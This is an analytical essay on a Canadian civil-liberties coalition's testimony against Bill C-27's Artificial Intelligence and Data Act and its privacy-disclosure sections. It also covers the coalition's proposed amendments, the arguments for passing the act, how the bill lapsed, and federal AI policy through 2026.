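ICLMG supported its case with a March 2023 report by Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism. She was "deeply concerned" that governments habitually exempt military and national-security AI from ordinary oversight. In passages ICLMG quoted, she also argued that governments use the fight against terrorism to bring in high-risk technologies by the "back door".

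Ní Aoláin wanted two draft European agreements to set a better example. She argued that the European Union's AI Act should regulate systems with military or dual uses, and that the Council of Europe's convention on AI should cover national defence. She thought leaving out defence would make the convention irrelevant to the region's most important human-rights concerns.

Neither agreement fully followed her advice. The EU's act, which became law in 2024, excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature that September, excludes national defence. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, as long as those activities respect international human-rights law. Canada signed the convention in February 2025.

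Canada was not unusual in wanting an exemption, and it is hard to agree with McSorley that it is "inconceivable" how anyone could justify one so broad. A tool that a company built only for a European intelligence agency would also fall outside the EU's act. But the EU's exclusion is narrower than subsection 3(2) because it depends on a system's purpose, so if police also use the system, the act applies to that use. The EU's act also places duties on public bodies, including police and border agencies, whereas AIDA would have exempted the RCMP and the CBSA as users. Copying the EU would therefore have given McSorley part of what he wanted, and it would have placed duties on these agencies, which deleting subsection 3(2) would not have done.

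### Giving personal information to security agencies

McSorley's first point to INDU was about privacy. Sections 47 and 48 of the CPPA would have let companies disclose personal information to the government without the person's knowledge or consent. Section 47 applied when a government institution asked for the information, identified its lawful authority, and indicated that it suspected the information related to national security, defence or international affairs. Section 48 let a company volunteer the information if the company itself suspected this. Both sections also let companies collect and use information to make such disclosures.

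He objected most strongly to section 48, contrasting it with section 45, which let companies report possible crimes and other breaches of the law. Under section 45, a company needed "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information related to a breach, which requires facts that would persuade a reasonable person. Under section 48, a company only had to suspect that the information "relates to" one of the three subjects, even if it didn't suspect a threat.

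A bank might notice, for example, that a customer regularly sends money to an aid group in a war zone. Without evidence of a crime, the bank could not report the customer under section 45. But it could easily suspect that the payments relate to international affairs, and section 48 would then let it send the customer's records to CSIS. This is an obvious concern for a coalition that includes aid organisations and Muslim groups.

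The coalition's case against section 47 is weaker. ICLMG wrote that the section allowed disclosure "solely" because an agency had a suspicion, and contrasted it with sections that required agencies to show lawful authority. But section 47 also required the agency to identify its lawful authority, as the text in Mondaq shows. The section on law-enforcement requests did not require reasonable grounds either. It required the agency to indicate that it wanted the information to enforce a law or investigate a breach of one. Section 47 was still broader, because it required no connection to any law.

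In Recommendations 2 and 3, ICLMG asked the committee to remove both sections. If the committee refused, it proposed three changes to each:

- Replace "suspects" with "reasonable grounds to believe".
- Require the information to relate to an "imminent threat".
- Allow only disclosure, without the extra powers to collect and use information.

McSorley argued that Parliament could safely remove the sections because other sections already allowed more targeted disclosure. Those sections work when someone may be breaking the law, but CSIS also investigates threats before anyone has committed a crime. A company that noticed a foreign government secretly gathering information on Canadian exiles might not know of any breach to report. The word "imminent" in the fallback would cause a similar problem, since espionage can go on for years without an imminent threat. Changing only the standard of proof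 would have answered much of his objection with fewer drawbacks.

At the end of the hearing, committee chair Joël Lightbound asked McSorley how section 47 differed from the existing Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). McSorley replied that "in fact it is the same". He said that ICLMG had objected to the exception in an earlier consultation on PIPEDA and that the committee now had a chance to fix it.

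His opening statement had not mentioned this, and a listener could easily have thought that the bill was creating a new power. The exception may still be a bad one, but defeating Bill C-27 would not remove it from PIPEDA, where it remained in force when the bill failed. The government introduced Bill C-36, which succeeded C-27 on privacy, on 15 June 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). Sections 46 and 47 use the same "suspects" standard.

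## What else did he find wrong with AIDA, and what became of it?

McSorley told INDU that AIDA as a whole, not just its national-security exemption, was "deeply flawed" and that the government should withdraw it in favour of a better-considered law. He objected to how the government had written the act, to its missing definitions and to its choice of regulator. Parliament never passed the act, and Canada still has no general law on AI.

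### How the government wrote the act

McSorley complained that the government had developed AIDA without proper public consultation. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, later told the committee that the act had surprised industry, academics and civil society. In INDU's *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*, she acknowledged that some private discussions might have taken place, and said the government explained its approach only nine months later, in a companion document.

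At McSorley's hearing, the Liberal MP Iqwinder Gaheer said Bill C-27 had gone through four years of consultation. That may be true of the privacy provisions, but AIDA was new in June 2022.

ICLMG also objected that AIDA left key terms to be defined in regulations, which cabinet would write after the act passed and with less scrutiny than Parliament gives a bill. Because the government had put AIDA in the same bill as its privacy reforms, one committee had to study both. ICLMG doubted that the committee could examine AIDA thoroughly or make up for the missing consultation.

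Once the House approves a bill at second reading, a committee cannot amend it beyond its original scope. ICLMG expected this rule to block the changes it thought most necessary, such as applying the act to government institutions or creating a properly independent regulator.

This helps explain why the coalition tried to stop AIDA before it reached the committee. ICLMG's *Party leaders urged to vote against the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), a joint letter of 14 March, asked the leaders of the Conservatives, the Bloc Québécois, the NDP and the Greens to oppose the bill at second reading. The Liberals had a minority of seats, so the opposition parties could have defeated it together. The House approved it at that stage six weeks later.

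On 25 September 2023, the day before INDU began its study, 45 organisations, experts and academics wrote to the minister, Champagne, asking him to take AIDA out of Bill C-27 so that the committee would have enough time for the privacy provisions. In the letter, which OpenMedia published, they said that improving AIDA would not mean "starting from scratch" and that Canada could still have AI regulation in effect in 2025.

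Their complaint about process became stronger in late November, when the minister sent INDU his amendments after the committee had heard McSorley and received more than 40 briefs. In a December letter that the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA, 2023) published, the signatories called the amended bill "effectively a fundamentally new piece of legislation" and asked the committee to let witnesses return. INDU questioned other witnesses about the amendments in early 2024, but by April nearly 60 signatories, now including companies, were calling for AIDA's withdrawal, according to ICLMG's *Key stakeholders call for withdrawal of controversial AI legislation* (2024).

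### The changes ICLMG proposed

In Recommendation 5 of its brief, ICLMG asked INDU to remove AIDA from the bill. It did not believe amendments could fix the act, but proposed some anyway because it thought Parliament might well pass it. This was a sensible precaution, although it also gave MPs who wanted to keep AIDA a list of amendments they could make instead of removing it.

**High-impact systems.** ICLMG pointed out that without a definition of "high-impact system", nobody could tell which technology AIDA's main duties would cover. A future cabinet could also weaken the definition without going back to Parliament. The coalition thought it was too crude to divide all AI into high-impact systems and everything else. In Recommendation 6, it asked for levels of risk modelled on the European Union's draft AI Act, so that the law would ban the most dangerous systems and place lighter duties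 on less risky ones. Because AIDA let companies decide whether their own systems were high-impact, the coalition also asked for equity and privacy audits, an idea it took from the legal organisation LEAF.

ICLMG's draft amendment would not have done this. It names unacceptable, high-impact and low-impact systems but leaves their definitions blank, and it does not ban the unacceptable ones. It also deletes "high-impact" from the sections setting out the main duties, so the same duties would apply to every AI system. The Conservative MP Rick Perkins later told INDU about a company in his riding that was training AI to tell scallops from surf clams. Under ICLMG's wording, that company would probably have needed an equity and privacy audit.

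The audits had problems too. ICLMG left their content to regulations, although it objected to leaving the definition of high-impact systems to regulations, and companies could have audited themselves. Sam Andrey warned the committee that AI auditing was not yet an established practice and that it was unclear whether computer scientists, accountants or lawyers should do it.

**Collective harm.** AIDA defined harm as an injury or loss to an individual. Suppose a company's software sorts travellers by risk and often picks out people from one community for extra questioning. Each traveller may lose only half an hour, which is not an injury, property damage or a financial loss, but border officers come to treat the whole community as suspect. AIDA's rules on biased output might have covered this if the software used race or religion, but bias would have been harder to prove if the software used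 travel history.

In Recommendation 7, ICLMG asked Parliament to extend the definition to harm suffered by an "identifiable group". Andrey agreed that the definition was too narrow, because some harm can be seen only by studying a whole population. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, also agreed, and gave the Cambridge Analytica scandal as an example of harm to democracy.

ICLMG's wording would have covered only part of this. It applied the existing categories of physical, psychological and economic harm to groups, and added damage to collective and public property. It did not mention democracy, culture or privacy, even though the coalition had cited threats to cultural rights and collective privacy as reasons for the change.

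McSorley told MPs that the AI and data commissioner would serve at the minister's discretion and have "no independence" to enforce the act. ISED's mandate includes promoting the AI industry, so the department would have had to both support companies and penalise them. In Recommendation 9, ICLMG proposed that the government consult opposition leaders on a commissioner, whom both houses of Parliament would then have to approve. The commissioner would have had separate staff and taken over the minister's powers to enforce the act.

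ICLMG had said in the same brief that the committee might not be able to create an adequate independent regulator at that stage. As a fallback, ICLMG proposed changing one subsection to allow for such a regulator, but admitted that this would not guarantee that the government created one.

Even people who wanted AIDA to pass shared this objection. Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, told INDU that the minister's amendments had improved the commissioner's position but that the office was still too closely tied to ISED.

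**Review.** Recommendation 10 would have required annual public reports and a parliamentary review every five years. If the review found faults, the minister would have had 90 days to present a plan to fix them. OpenMedia's Matthew Hatfield wanted a first review within two years, which seems more suitable for AI. As Scassa noted, generative AI reached the public in November 2022, five months after the government introduced AIDA, and the bill was poorly suited to it. ICLMG's version would at least have let the commissioner send Parliament a special report on an urgent problem at any time.

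### What he told MPs

The Conservative MP Ryan Williams asked each witness to rate AIDA from one, meaning terrible, to ten. McSorley gave it a two. Andrey gave it "maybe a three", and Hatfield put it between a three and an "undeciphered symbol", because nobody knew what the final version would contain. Most of the panel came from advocacy groups that had already criticised the bill, so these scores are weak evidence of what experts generally thought.

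Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay of the Bloc Québécois asked whether self-regulation was the best solution. Champagne had recently announced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI. McSorley answered, "Very simply, no." He acknowledged that there was no data yet on how companies were responding to the code, so he was rejecting self-regulation on principle. That is reasonable, because a company can ignore a voluntary code when following it becomes expensive.

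Tony Van Bynen, a Liberal MP, worried that Canada was already behind the technology and asked how long it would take to start again. McSorley replied that, by the minister's estimate, AIDA's regulations would not be ready until 2025, and that the government could use that time to consult the public and write a better law.

But starting again would have taken longer than finishing the regulations. The government would have had to hold a consultation, draft a new bill, get it through Parliament and then write regulations for that bill too. Bill C-27 had taken 15 months to get from introduction to the start of committee study. To take effect in 2025, a replacement would have had to pass unusually quickly and contain most of its rules in the act itself.

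### The case for passing AIDA

In April 2023, 75 AI experts urged Parliament to pass AIDA quickly despite its possible flaws, according to Tech Newsday's *Experts urge changes to proposed Canadian privacy, AI laws before today's hearing*.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the Montreal institute Mila, explained this view to MPs in early 2024. In INDU's *Evidence of meeting #108 for Industry, Science and Technology*, he said AI more capable than humans might arrive within two decades, or even a few years. Given that uncertainty, he thought an imperfect law that the government could adapt later was better than no law or a long delay.

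Bengio supported AIDA "broadly" but wanted it to be stronger. He estimated that the government could not enforce it for about two years, so he asked for some provisions to apply at once. These would require developers of the most capable systems to register them, report on their safety, and show that a system was safe before they finished training it.

Régis also considered the law urgent, partly because Canada would have more influence on international rules if it had clear rules at home. Elissa Strome, who runs Canada's national AI research strategy at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, told the committee that the country could not delay. She argued that regulation would help innovation by giving companies more stability.

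Bengio and ICLMG disagreed most clearly about what would happen after the act passed. Bengio thought that relying on regulations would let the government keep up with new technology, while ICLMG feared it would let the government weaken the rules with little scrutiny. They also worried about different dangers. When Bengio asked for national-security risks to count as high-impact, he had in mind systems that could help someone build weapons or launch cyberattacks, whereas McSorley was more concerned about how the security agencies themselves would use AI.

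Andrey's position was closer to McSorley's than one might expect from his higher score. He told INDU that the bill failed to provide a responsible framework, and he offered his main amendments "if AIDA is moving forward". He thought Parliament could fix how the act would be enforced, but he did not ask it to pass the act quickly.

Withdrawing AIDA risked leaving Canada with no AI law. Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada accepted that risk at McSorley's hearing, arguing that a bad law was not better than nothing. In his answer on timing, McSorley assumed that the government would return with a better bill, but he could not guarantee this.

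Losing AIDA would change little about the agencies' own conduct, since the act exempted them. But people harmed by high-impact systems that companies sold to the RCMP and CBSA, or that private employers and banks used, would have to rely on older laws.

### How the bill failed

On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament, which ended the session. Bill C-27, which was still before INDU, lapsed along with the other government bills that had not passed.

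Scassa told the committee that the lack of consultation had led to misconceptions about AIDA and made it very difficult to move forward. Her testimony supports McSorley's complaint about process. A less disputed bill might have passed before the session ended, but she did not credit his campaign, or anyone else's, with stopping the bill.

### Federal AI policy since then

Scassa thought it was clear that the government would not revive AIDA. She argued that Canada still had AI regulation without it, although 92% of Canadians believed it had none, according to a KPMG survey she cited. Privacy law already applies to many uses of AI, and federal departments must follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. But many of the other measures are voluntary, and she found oversight often lacking.

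On 4 June 2026, the government launched a national strategy called AI for All. Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence, described it to INDU on 15 June (*Evidence, Number 045*, 2026). The strategy aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from about 12% to 60% by 2034, and it doubles the budget of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. When the Bloc MP Gabriel Ste-Marie asked whether a bill like AIDA would accompany the strategy, Solomon talked about its goals and investments but did not answer yes or no.

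The government introduced two narrower bills that month. The safe social media bill would restrict social media for children under 16 and place safety duties on AI chatbots. Bill C-36, the new privacy bill, would require more transparency when an automated system makes decisions about someone's mortgage or job. Neither is a general law on AI. Solomon also pointed to the existing voluntary code, so the government still relies partly on the self-regulation that McSorley rejected.

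The government may have partly met another of McSorley's requests. In 2022 he asked for a public directory of the algorithmic tools that federal bodies use, and Solomon told INDU that a government register now lists about 413 uses of AI. Solomon did not say whether the register includes tools used by CSIS or CSE.

In 2026 McSorley campaigned against Bill C-22, the lawful access bill. In FIPA's *The federal government has rammed the controversial Lawful Access Act through Parliament* (2026), he called it one of the greatest threats to privacy in two decades. He did not mention AI in that comment or in his testimony on the bill. He had objected that service providers would have to keep sensitive data about their users for up to a year. The House reduced the limit for metadata to six months, according to The Dispute Index's *Canada Bill C-22* (2026). Geist (2026) reports in *I Obviously Believe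 It Can* that the Senate passed the bill with amendments on 3 December by 58 votes to 6, and that it now returns to the House.
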